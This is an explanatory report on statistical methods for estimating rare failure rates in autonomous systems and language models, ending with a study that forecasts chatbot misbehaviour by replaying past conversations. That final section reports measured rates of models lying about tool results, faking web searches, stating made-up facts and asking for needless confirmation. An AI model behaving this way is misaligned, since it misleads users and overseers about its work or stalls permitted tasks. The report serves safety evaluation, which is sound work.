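The failures fell into four groups, combining sun or rain with a small or large difference in speed. In one crash, sunlight blinded the camera, and OpenPilot's vision software correctly gave a high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead. The planning software used that estimate poorly and accelerated into the car. The simulation had no radar, which many real cars with OpenPilot use, so some of these crashes might not happen on the road.

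Innes and Ramamoorthy tested a car changing lanes on a motorway in four-second simulated runs. Only the errors of its lidar detector varied, and these came from a statistical model fitted to 65,500 real detections. The researchers measured how close each run came to failure by its margins on four traffic rules. They started with 250 runs and discarded the 25 safest at each stage. The table gives violations per 100,000 runs, with reference values from 100,000 plain runs.

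| Rule | Reference | Plain sampling, 250 runs | Learned importance sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 910 | 1,200 | 0.7 | 880 |
| No unnecessary braking | 200 | 0 | almost 0 | 150 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 360 | 0 | almost 0 | 470 |
| Don't go faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

Splitting came closest for the first three rules, but the budgets weren't equal. Because each stage keeps 90% of the runs, splitting needs about 45 stages for the most common violation and 94 for the rarest. That adds roughly 1,100 to 2,400 partial runs to the original 250. With as many complete runs, plain sampling would have found an average of three to twelve violations of each of the first three rules, so the fact that it found none is weak evidence about which method is better. It would probably still have missed the rarest violation.

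The splitting estimate for that violation is seven times too high. Its reported spread, ±180 per 100,000, is also impossible for five repetitions that average 35, because no estimate can be below zero. At least one of the published figures must therefore be wrong. Innes and Ramamoorthy report that discarding too few or too many runs at a time often led to "extinctions" for this rule, in which all runs have the same margin and there are no better ones to copy. This can happen when every run inherits its lowest margin from the same ancestor.

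Zaker and colleagues studied two self-driving cars that move into the same middle lane from opposite sides. The first car can detect the second, calculate the time to collision and return to its original lane if that time is ten seconds or less. They used six nested ellipses around each car as thresholds. A run passes a stage when the two cars' ellipses of that size touch, and contact between the smallest pair counts as a collision. They repeated the procedure 100 times with 100 runs per stage, and varied the size of the region in which the first car can detect the second.

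| Size of the awareness region, relative to the smallest ellipse | Splitting, collisions per million | Plain sampling, collisions per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 191 | 180 |
| 1.6275 | 86 | 79 |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 0.54 | 0 |

Enlarging the region by 10%, or about half a metre at the front and back of the car, reduced the estimated risk by a factor of about 350. A designer could hardly learn this from plain sampling, because it gave only zeros for the three largest regions.

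The two methods agree well where both found collisions, but the zeros are harder to interpret. Zaker and colleagues don't clearly state how many plain runs they used. A rate of exactly 79 per million implies at least a million. If they also used a million for the third row, they should have seen about eight collisions, with only about a one in 2,000 chance of seeing none. Either they used fewer runs there or the splitting estimate is too high. The collision rates are also somewhat too high in absolute terms, because the smallest ellipses can touch when two cars side by side are still about 0.7 metres apart.

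### Smoother stages: neural bridge sampling

Splitting treats a run just short of the threshold as worthless. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one. They multiply the probability of each case that has not failed by

e^(−β × distance from failure)

When β = 0, cases occur at their ordinary frequencies. As β rises, cases far from failure become less likely, until almost only failures remain. The method raises β in stages, estimates a ratio for each stage, and multiplies the ratios to estimate the failure rate, much as splitting does.

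The smooth penalty lets the method use the gradient of the safety score, meaning the direction in which a small change would make the case more dangerous. A neural network also reshapes the cases at each stage into a standard bell curve. Neighbouring stages then overlap more, and the ratio between them is easier to estimate.

The researchers gave every method the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator queries and ran ten trials. The table shows the typical error as a percentage of the true failure rate, calculated from their mean squared errors.

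| Test | Failures per million | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test problem | 3.6 | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 240 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing agent AttentionAgentRacer | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

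Neural bridge sampling did best throughout. However, Sinha and colleagues count a score and its gradient together as one query, which could take more computation than the single score that plain sampling needs. The racing game provides no gradients, so they used a surrogate model there. The errors for the racing agents leave out bias, because even two million plain runs could not establish the agents' true failure rates precisely.

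For the car on the hill, other researchers had formally verified that the controller would succeed from any starting position in a certain range if the car began at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, and it failed 16 times per million runs. Ordinary splitting did worse than plain sampling here because the failures lie in a thin, strangely shaped region. Random changes to a case seldom move it along that region, so the copies don't spread through it well.

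The racing agents show why a developer might use some of the verification budget to get this precision. Their average scores were 903 and 899, but the agent with the higher average was more than twice as likely to have a disastrous race.

### Failures without warning

Splitting assumes that runs that come close to failure are good places to look for failures, but near misses and failures may have different causes. A tester can learn about steering and braking from a run in which a cyclist passes within 20 centimetres of the car, but learns nothing about a controller that suddenly freezes on an empty street.

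Suppose the robot hits one cyclist per million trips after a gradual approach, as in the six-stage example, and a memory fault also makes it swerve into a wall on nine trips per million. The swerves happen at random moments, with no change in any distance or speed beforehand. The first stage discards 90% of the trips because no cyclist came near, although the fault is just as likely on those. The 6,000 runs together have at most a 5% chance of including a swerve. At least 19 tests in 20 therefore give an estimate of about one failure per million, with an apparent error of 23%, when the true rate is ten per million.

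*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) proves that a broad family of splitting methods gives correct estimates on average, even with a poor measure of closeness. That doesn't help someone who runs the test once, because only the average over very many tests is correct. If a swerve occurs among the first 1,000 runs, the estimate jumps to at least about 1,000 per million.

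Splitting can also miss brief failures that do have a warning. *Numerical study of extreme mechanical force exerted by a turbulent flow* (Lestang, Bouchet and Lévêque, 2020) tried to sample the moments when a simulated turbulent fluid pushes hardest on a square obstacle. It used the force itself as the measure of closeness and started with 32 runs. After 181 rounds, all 32 runs descended from the initial run with the highest force, and none exceeded that force. Starting with 256 runs gave the same result. Each extreme push was over before the copies could diverge from their parent. Similarly, if a tester restarts a simulation from a tenth of a second before a robot hits a wall, every copy will hit the wall too.

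Lestang and colleagues could diagnose this because they also had one very long ordinary simulation, which contained 104 independent extreme events. In that simulation, the fluid's shear along the sides of the obstacle rose before the force did. A measure based on shear might therefore have given the copies more time, although the researchers did not establish that it would.

Testers of an AI system seldom have such a record, but they can collect known failures, including those of earlier versions, and plot the closeness measure over the last few seconds of each. If the measure looked ordinary until the moment of failure, splitting on it will probably miss similar failures. Testers can also trace the final failures back to the first stage, because a hundred failures with one common ancestor are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. Runs that jump straight from a safe level to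 failure are another warning sign.

Repeating the whole test with a second measure, such as the robot's uncertainty about its own position, can reveal kinds of failure that the first one discarded. Norden and colleagues suggest combining several measures because any single one biases the search. But two measures may agree because both miss the same fault, and neither distance nor uncertainty would predict the swerve. Adding ordinary random runs helps find only the more frequent of these unpredicted failures. By the rule of three, 6,000 runs without such a failure rule out a rate above one in 2,000, while ruling out a rate above nine per million would take about 330,000 runs.

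For a sudden fault that the company already knows about, a direct test takes less simulation. If service records show the memory fault on 30 trips per million, the tester can trigger it in a few hundred simulated trips and count the crashes. If 30% end in a crash, the fault causes nine crashes per million trips.

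## How should the budget be divided between well observed and poorly observed states?

A company with 10,000 simulated runs for its delivery robot must divide them among ordinary trips, heavy rain and flooded crossings. The best division depends on what the company wants to learn. One division measures the overall failure rate most precisely, another gives the strongest assurance when every run passes, and a third suits a company whose main fear is the damage a robot could do in a flood.

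### Measuring the overall failure rate

If the tester runs nᵢ simulations in stratum i and sees kᵢ failures, the estimate of the overall failure rate is Σ wᵢkᵢ/nᵢ. Its variance is

Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² / nᵢ, where σᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

One more run in stratum i reduces the variance by about wᵢ²σᵢ²/nᵢ². If that run costs cᵢ, the reduction per unit of money is wᵢ²σᵢ²/(cᵢnᵢ²). As long as this figure is higher in one stratum than in another, the tester gains by moving money there, so the best division makes it equal everywhere. Solving for nᵢ gives

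nᵢ ∝ wᵢσᵢ / √cᵢ

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who in 1934 published the version where every sample uses the same amount of the budget. A stratum gets more runs if it is common, its results vary a lot, or each of its runs uses little of the budget. The table compares three ways to divide the robot's 10,000 runs when every run uses the same amount of the budget.

| Division | Ordinary | Heavy rain | Floods | Relative standard error |
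|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 9,890 | 100 | 10 | 125% |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 30% |
| Neyman allocation | 6,494 (65%) | 2,075 (21%) | 1,431 (14%) | 25% |

Fixing the proportion of floods in the test barely reduces the 128% error of 10,000 random trips, because it only removes random variation in the number of floods. Neyman allocation is as precise as about 263,000 random trips. It gives floods 14% of the runs, although they cause 82% of the failures, because an undetected problem on ordinary trips would affect far more trips.

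Suppose a flood run costs four times as much as other runs because it has to simulate water. Floods then get 8% of the runs instead of 14%, but those runs use a quarter of the budget.

The formula depends on the failure rates, which the tester is trying to measure, but rough guesses are good enough. If the company believed that the robot failed in one flood per 1,000, rather than one in 20, it would give floods only 2.4% of the runs, and the error would rise from 25% to 32%. An equal split requires no guesses and gives an error slightly below 32%.

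As with importance sampling, rare failures on ordinary trips cause most of the remaining variance. Only about one test in 150 includes such a failure, and in the others the tester will calculate an error of about 15% instead of 25%.

### When no run has failed

Suppose a software update seems to have cured the robot, and all 10,000 runs pass. Every estimated σᵢ is now zero, so Neyman allocation gives no guidance. The tester can still calculate an upper bound by extending the rule of three to several strata. The probability of a clean test is

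(1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × … ≈ e^−(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …)

Requiring this probability to be at least 5% gives

n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … ≤ 3

The left side is the number of failures that the tester should have expected. A clean test is therefore compatible with any set of failure rates that would have led to three expected failures or fewer. One expected failure in stratum i means a failure rate of 1/nᵢ there, which adds wᵢ/nᵢ to the overall rate. In the worst case, all three lie in the stratum where this ratio is largest, so the joint 95% bound is

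overall failure rate ≤ about 3 × (largest wᵢ/nᵢ)

| Division of 10,000 clean runs | Bound on the overall rate, per 100,000 | Bound for floods alone |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 30 | 26% |
| Neyman allocation from the old failure rates | 46 | 0.2% |
| Equal | 89 | 0.09% |

Proportional testing makes the ratio of probability to number of runs equal to 1/n in every stratum, where n is the total number of runs. Any other division gives some stratum less than its proportional share, which raises the largest ratio and weakens the bound. So a state's rarity alone does not justify extra runs. Ten simulated floods without a failure are little evidence about how the system handles floods, but if floods occur on one trip in 1,000, even a 26% failure rate in them would add only 26 failures per 100,000 trips.

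The division should change if a stratum is under-observed. Suppose the company has always suspended its service in bad weather, so it has 98,900 clean real trips in ordinary conditions with the current software and none in rain or floods. If it now starts running in all weather, the robot might fail on every wet trip, which would mean 1,100 failures per 100,000 trips. Simulating 1,000 trips in rain and 100 in floods would lower the bound to 3 per 100,000, provided that simulated runs count as much as real ones. Every stratum would then have the same ratio, and the company should divide any further runs in proportion to use again. In general, existing evidence should count as part of nᵢ, and new runs should go to whichever stratum has the largest ratio.

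### What justifies extra runs in a rare state

The joint bound allows for all the failures occurring in ordinary conditions. If the company has good evidence that failures are concentrated in floods, it can get a much lower bound. Suppose earlier versions and the robot's design justify assuming that it fails at most a tenth as often in rain as in floods, and at most a hundredth as often in ordinary conditions as in floods. If the company then spends all 10,000 runs on floods and they all pass, the bound on the overall rate is about 0.36 per 100,000, roughly 80 times lower than under proportional testing. But this bound depends on the assumption being correct. If the update made the robot misread a new type of kerb, the company would have no test in ordinary conditions that could reveal it.

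Greater harm also justifies extra runs. If a failure in stratum i does harm hᵢ, the expected harm per trip is Σ wᵢhᵢpᵢ, and the same argument as before bounds it at 3 times the largest wᵢhᵢ/nᵢ. The best division after a clean test is therefore

nᵢ ∝ wᵢhᵢ

If a failure in a flood does 100 times as much harm as any other, floods get about 9% of the runs, or 910 instead of 10. If the company also already knows that the robot fails in floods, Neyman allocation assigns runs in proportion to wᵢhᵢσᵢ, and floods get 94%. Somebody has to choose the factor of 100, because testing can't determine it.

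An inspector may also want a guarantee for each stratum, because a low average failure rate can hide a high rate in one of them. To show that the failure rate is below 1% in every stratum, the tester needs 299 runs without a failure in each, no matter how rare the stratum is, so the robot's three strata require 897 runs. The tester doesn't need to correct for testing several strata at once, because a robot that fails more than 1% of the time in any one stratum has less than a 5% chance of passing that stratum's runs.

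Even good systems may not pass. With 50 strata, the plan takes 14,950 runs, and a robot that fails 0.1% of the time in every stratum has about a one in three million chance of completing them all without a failure. To pass such a robot, the inspector would have to allow a few failures in each stratum, which requires even more runs.

Finally, the company may not know how common a state is. In a new city, it might have records of 1,000 real trips, none of them in a flood. The estimated share of floods is then zero, so a proportional test would include none. By the rule of three, floods may still make up to 0.3% of trips, and a cautious tester would use that figure and simulate 30 flooded trips. The combined bound then holds with a confidence of at least 90%, not 95%, because the limits on the share and on the failure rate can each be wrong 5% of the time.

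After a certain number of simulated floods, better records reduce the error more than further runs do. In the original city, the recorded share of floods has a relative error of 32%. With 1,431 simulated floods, the estimated number of failures caused by floods has an error of about 34%, and simulating ten times as many would reduce this only to 32%. The 25% error for Neyman allocation was calculated as if the company knew the shares exactly. Including the uncertainty in the shares raises it to about 36%.

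### Dividing the budget in rounds

Testers seldom know the failure rates beforehand, but they can estimate them in a pilot round and use the estimates to divide the next round. This can go wrong when the pilot finds no failures in some states. Suppose the company spends 1,000 of its 10,000 runs on a pilot split equally among floods, rain and ordinary trips, and sees 17 failures in floods and none elsewhere, which is a typical result. The estimated σᵢ is zero for rain and ordinary trips, so Neyman allocation sends the other 9,000 runs to floods. The final estimate is about 5 failures per 100,000 trips, with an apparent error below 5%. But the company has only 333 runs on ordinary trips, and seeing no failures in them is compatible with an overall rate of almost 900 per 100,000.

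A simple remedy is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each stratum's results. For a stratum with k failures in n tests, the estimated failure rate is then (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is never zero.

| Rule after the pilot | Ordinary | Heavy rain | Floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
| One imaginary failure and success added | 8,873 | 90 | 37 |

The cautious rule sends nearly everything to ordinary trips, because 333 clean runs are weak evidence about 98.9% of the robot's use. With the pilot included, this division gives a relative error of about 36%, worse than the ideal 25% but far better than random testing. As clean ordinary runs accumulate, their estimated σᵢ falls and later rounds can shift back toward rain and floods, so it helps to use several small rounds instead of one large one. A minimum share for every stratum also protects against the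 tester misjudging one early on.

Updating the division can also make the estimates slightly too low. A stratum that shows unusually few failures in the pilot gets few further runs, so its estimate stays too low, while one that shows unusually many gets more runs, which correct its estimate. A tester can avoid this bias by using the pilot only for planning, fixing the division after it, and calculating the estimate only from the later rounds.

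The tester also needs a stopping rule. Three possible tests are to pass a system if it has no failures in 299 runs, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628. Used alone, each tests whether the failure rate is below 1%, with a 5% chance of wrongly passing a system whose rate is exactly 1%. If the tester checks at all three points and stops at the first pass, that chance rises to about 9%. The tester should either fix the number of runs in advance or use a wider error margin that remains valid whenever the test stops.

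### A surrogate model that chooses each run

Strata are crude because floods five and forty centimetres deep count as the same situation. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a surrogate model to choose individual situations. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses the results so far to predict the chance of failure f̂(x) in each situation x. It also gives an uncertainty σ̂(x), which is larger far from any tested situation. The method needs only a pass or fail result from each run.

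A rule for choosing the next run from a surrogate model is called an acquisition function. In every round, Moss and colleagues use three of them to choose one run each:

- Uncertainty exploration picks the situation with the highest σ̂(x) × p(x)^(1/αt), where p(x) is its probability in real use, t is the number of the round and α is a constant.
- Boundary refinement picks the situation with the highest [f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1σ̂(x)] × p(x)^(1/αt). The product f̂(1 − f̂) is largest when the predicted chance of failure is 50%, so this rule traces the edge of a failure region.
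- Failure region sampling draws a situation at random from the predicted failure region, at the frequencies of real use.

The exponent 1/αt makes the search start with common situations and give rarer ones more weight later. A situation that is 1,000 times less likely than another counts for a thousandth as much when αt is 1 and half as much when αt is 10.

The method estimates the failure rate without further simulation. It uses the surrogate to classify 250,000 situations on a grid as failures or passes, and weights each by its probability in real use.

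Moss and colleagues tested the three rules on an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions. Each combination of rules had 90 runs and five repetitions.

| Rules used | Share of runs that failed | Error in the estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 94% |
| Failure region sampling | 71% | 22% |
| Boundary refinement and failure region sampling | 44% | 25% |
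| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Exploration provides most of the accuracy. With five repetitions, the difference between 4.4% and 3.6% could easily be due to chance. The other two rules are useful for finding failures to fix, since all three together found about 27 in 90 runs, while exploration found four. Boundary refinement on its own can use its whole budget around the first failure region it finds. Search methods that keep returning one kind of failure have the same weakness.

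With 999 runs on the same problem, the full method had an error of 0.7%. The same surrogate fitted to evenly or randomly spread situations had errors of 17% to 27%. On a problem with three smooth regions, however, an ordinary grid did almost as well, with an error of 0.28% compared with 0.12% for the full method.

They then applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. A flight simulator generated each image from the aircraft's distance to the runway and the angle of its approach. A run counted as a failure if the network missed the runway. The network failed in 571 of 999 runs, and the estimated failure rate in use was 0.58%. At that rate, 999 random approaches would contain about six failures. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs.

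An estimated failure rate can stop changing and still be wrong, because it doesn't reflect failure regions that the tests haven't found. Moss and colleagues had no independent failure rate to compare with their estimate for the runway detector, and checking that estimate to within 10% would take about 17,000 random runs. Their estimate also depends on assumed frequencies of distances and angles, which they suggest replacing with frequencies from flight records.

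The method may be hard to extend to situations with more variables. The runway test varied only two and left out weather, time of day and other runways. With 500 values per variable, a grid has 250,000 points for two variables but about 16 quadrillion for six. Moss and colleagues propose other sampling methods for such cases. The time to fit the Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of runs.

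### Testing what is new and testing what is dangerous

A tester can choose runs that differ from all earlier ones or runs that are likely to fail. For the robot, choosing by novelty would favour the carnival procession, which is harmless but unlike anything in the records, while choosing by risk would favour floods. The failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues chooses by risk, so it can miss new kinds of failure.

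Chip designers have studied a similar choice on a large scale. They simulate a chip before manufacturing it and keep a list of coverage points, which are functions or combinations of settings that at least one test must exercise. *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification* (Bennett and Eder, 2025) found that about 90% of the research it examined used such a list. Most companies still rely on random tests within limits that engineers set, and many of these tests repeat what earlier ones did.

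*Supervised Learning for Coverage-Directed Test Selection in Simulation-Based Verification* (Masamba, Eder and Blackmore, 2022) describes an attempt to predict which tests would reach the coverage points not yet reached on an Infineon radar chip. Each test takes about two hours to simulate, and full coverage takes around two million random tests. Generating a test takes much less time, so it makes sense to generate many and simulate only the promising ones.

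A point that no test has reached offers no positive examples for training a classifier. The method therefore sorts the roughly 6,000 points into almost 200 groups of related functions. For each group with unreached points, it trains a classifier to distinguish tests that reached other points in the group from tests that reached none of them. It then simulates the test that each classifier scores highest, and retrains the classifiers after every round.

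In *Hybrid Intelligent Testing in Simulation-Based Verification* (2022), Masamba, Eder and Blackmore also tried selecting tests by novelty, which requires no coverage data. Their model learns what past tests look like and ranks new ones by how different they are. Combining the two methods reached 99% coverage with the fewest tests, and the table shows how many each method needed.

| Coverage reached | Random | Coverage-directed, decision tree | Coverage-directed, naive Bayes | Novelty | Combination |
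|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 12,866 | 11,770 | 9,614 | 9,049 | 9,914 |
| 98% | 29,300 | 27,179 | 22,731 | 22,132 | 21,848 |
| 99% | 44,200 | 41,458 | 35,960 | 37,227 | 36,223 |

Coverage-directed selection with naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, needed 18.6% fewer tests than random selection to reach 99% coverage. Combining coverage-directed and novelty-driven selection needed 18% fewer. From their second set of experiments, Masamba and colleagues conclude that seeking diversity speeds up coverage more than targeting the missing points. However, the coverage-directed method in that comparison used a decision tree. The naive Bayes version was behind novelty-driven selection at 95% and 98% coverage but ahead at 99%. This pattern makes sense because a classifier has little data to learn from early on, while a test can be new in many ways unrelated to the last missing points.

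These savings are modest compared with the thousandfold reductions from importance sampling, partly because a tester who wants to reach every point can't concentrate on a few dangerous ones. The savings could be larger, since about 3,000 well-chosen tests cover every point on this chip. Masamba and colleagues found no significant advantage over random testing beyond 99% coverage, so the method gave little help with the last 60 or so points.

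The experiments used a set of 86,000 tests that included those 3,000, so effective tests were much more common than in ordinary chip development. The saving on two million real tests could be larger or smaller than 18%. The researchers also did not count the faults that each method found. They point out that faults can lie outside the coverage list, which is a reason to keep some tests that don't target it.

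Bennett and Eder warn that a selector that learns as it goes may stop exploring parts of the chip and get worse over time, because it influences which tests it will learn from next. What was novel at the start also stops being novel, so the model needs regular retraining. Reserving a share of the budget for random tests would provide data that the selector did not choose.

### Adaptive checking of language model answers

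Two 2026 preprints studied how to divide a limited budget for checking language models' answers. Their methods choose among answers a model has already produced, not among simulated states, so the preprints are only indirect evidence about testing rare situations, but they do show when an adaptive rule beats a simple one.

Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, used programming tasks and mathematics problems. A checker can run a program's tests or compare an answer with the correct one, but the budget covers only part of the total cost. Each rule decides what to check from the model's uncertainty about its own words, relative to the expected cost of the check. The rules were:

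- a single threshold for all answers
- an adaptive rule that learns from the results of each check
- a separate threshold for each of four cost groups, so that each group has about the same share of its answers checked
- a gated rule, which uses a warm-up test to choose between the single threshold and separate ones

For a 20% budget, the table shows the percentage of checked answers that were wrong. A higher percentage means fewer checks were wasted on correct answers.

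| Model and task | Random | Single threshold | Adaptive | Separate thresholds | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 54.6 | 61.0 | 61.9 | 66.1 | 65.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B, programming | 63.8 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 83.7 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, programming | 52.7 | 54.5 | 55.3 | 61.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 24.6 | 38.4 | 31.0 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B, mathematics | 60.8 | 77.4 | 68.1 | 75.8 | 77.4 |

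The adaptive rule gained less than one percentage point over the single threshold on programming but lost seven to nine points on mathematics. Separate thresholds did better on programming but not on mathematics. With a 10% budget, they gained 17 points for LLaMA3 on programming but lost 20 points for Qwen3 on mathematics.

Yang attributes the gains to differences between groups in what the uncertainty score means. If the score predicts errors well for cheap answers and badly for expensive ones, a single threshold treats the scores as comparable when they are not. Giving each group its own share of the budget avoids this problem. But if the scores are comparable, equal shares force the checker to spend money on groups with few errors. The gated rule avoided the large losses, but its warm-up test needed half the data, which may be too much for a tester with a small budget.

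A rule can also have a higher percentage of wrong answers among those it checks without finding more errors. For Qwen3 on programming, Yang's rates for each cost group imply that both kinds of threshold found about 64 errors. Separate thresholds needed about 6% fewer checks, but more of those checks were in the higher-cost groups. The models are small or old by 2026 standards, so the effects may differ in size for newer ones.

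*Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different goal, certifying as many answers as possible within the budget. Each answer must pass several kinds of check, which differ in price. If a check costs c and an answer's average score on it exceeds the required threshold by Δ, the cost of certifying that the answer passes that check is proportional to c/Δ². Halving the margin therefore quadruples the cost.

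The rule estimates the effort needed to certify each answer and works on the one that appears to need the least. It also ensures that no combination of answer and check goes unexamined for too long. The error margins remain valid however often the results are examined, so the rule can certify an answer at any point. It stops when the remaining budget is too small for another check.

The researchers tested this on 100 school mathematics questions, with three kinds of check for each answer. The adaptive rule certified more answers than an even division of the budget or a rule that ignored prices. With limited budgets, the even division certified almost none, which the formula for the error margin helps explain. To keep the chance of any false certificate to 5%, even an answer that passes every time needs more than 160 repetitions of each check, so an even division would make nearly 49,000 checks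 before it certified anything.

The certificates show that an answer passes the checks, but it could still be wrong. In two of the three checks, the model that wrote the answer solved the question again, so a mistake it makes consistently could pass both. Xue and colleagues also drew the results of repeated checks from a stored set instead of running the checks again.

Their goal is best met by leaving difficult cases until last, but a safety tester usually needs to start with them. If the robot company applied the rule to its strata, with the same required pass rate in each, it would probably certify ordinary conditions first and use up its budget before determining whether the robot can cross a flood.

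## Can replayed conversations predict how often a new language model will misbehave?

Chatbot developers have an advantage over the delivery company because their records contain millions of real situations, most of which they can restart almost exactly. A saved conversation holds nearly everything a chatbot uses to write its next reply. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which uses such records to test a model before its release. In their method, called deployment simulation, an unreleased model writes the next reply in real conversations that users had with an older model, and the researchers count how often the new model misbehaves.

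Replaying past conversations is plain random sampling from the operating distribution as it was last month. Each run stops after one reply from the new model, because the user's later messages were responses to the old model.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Call the unreleased model X and the model in current use Y. The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest. The part that remains is called a prefix.
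2. Have X write the next reply to each prefix, in a copy of the environment that real users get.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and count the replies that the grader flags. The flagged share, written r(X → Y), is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the results.

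Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out conversations that included file attachments, and those from business customers or users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content or conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine are forms of misalignment, such as lying about what a tool returned.

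GPT-5 graded the replies both before and after release. If it consistently mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones, the error raises both the forecast and the rate measured after release. The results therefore show how well the method predicts the rate of misbehaviour GPT-5 measures, which may differ from the true rate.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, so the GPT-5.4 forecasts are the best evidence. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set, used for the main results, on 20 April. By then the model had been released, but no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

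Across 60 forecasts for the three models, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

These figures need a comparison, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the published rates, and assuming that it would behave like GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both methods. Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies, are as follows.

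| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Stating made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this behavior would become less common, but it became more common, at 21 times the forecast rate. But the simulation also predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which no one could have predicted from the old rates alone.

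The data did not support the team's first hypothesis, that the forecasts would be more accurate than the previous model's rates. The forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The score measures how surprising each observed count would be if the forecast were correct, so common kinds affect it most. The gain on lying about tools roughly cancels the loss on made-up facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

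Williams and colleagues stress that the forecasts did better where behaviour had changed. The forecasts were more accurate than the old rates for eight of the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. However, this comparison includes only cases in which the old rates were wrong by at least that much, and a developer can't know before release which cases those will be.

### The comparison with difficult prompts

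The second hypothesis concerned OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", which are real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts are useful for finding failures, but the failure rate on them doesn't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, just as a test made up only of floods wouldn't measure how often the robot fails. To forecast the real rate, the researchers fitted a line relating three earlier models' results on these prompts to their real rates. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

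When a rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the challenging prompts. The simulation was right for 84% of large changes when the researchers also counted kinds of misbehaviour that have no challenging prompts. Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts predicted no direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4.

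The formal test of the frequencies is also less clear than the 92% result. The forecasts registered before release did not significantly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.13), but the revised ones did (p = 0.006). The team then corrected an error that had made the prompts look worse, which raised p to 0.047. They had seen the outcomes by then, so they don't present the final result as confirmation.

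### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model different things or because the simulation differs from the real service. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate the two by also replaying its own conversations:

forecast / real rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / real rate]

In the first ratio, only the source of the prefixes changes, so it measures the effect of using old conversations. In the second, the model and the kind of conversation are the same, so any difference comes from the simulated environment. The two errors can partly cancel.

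Differences between the replay environment and the real service caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the service, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Chance can't explain the miss on calculator hacking. If the researchers replayed all of their roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, about three replies were flagged, but the real rate would have produced about 70. They suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the real service's, and they say they have since fixed this.

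The age of the conversations also matters. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. This suggests using only the most recent conversations. However, OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation.

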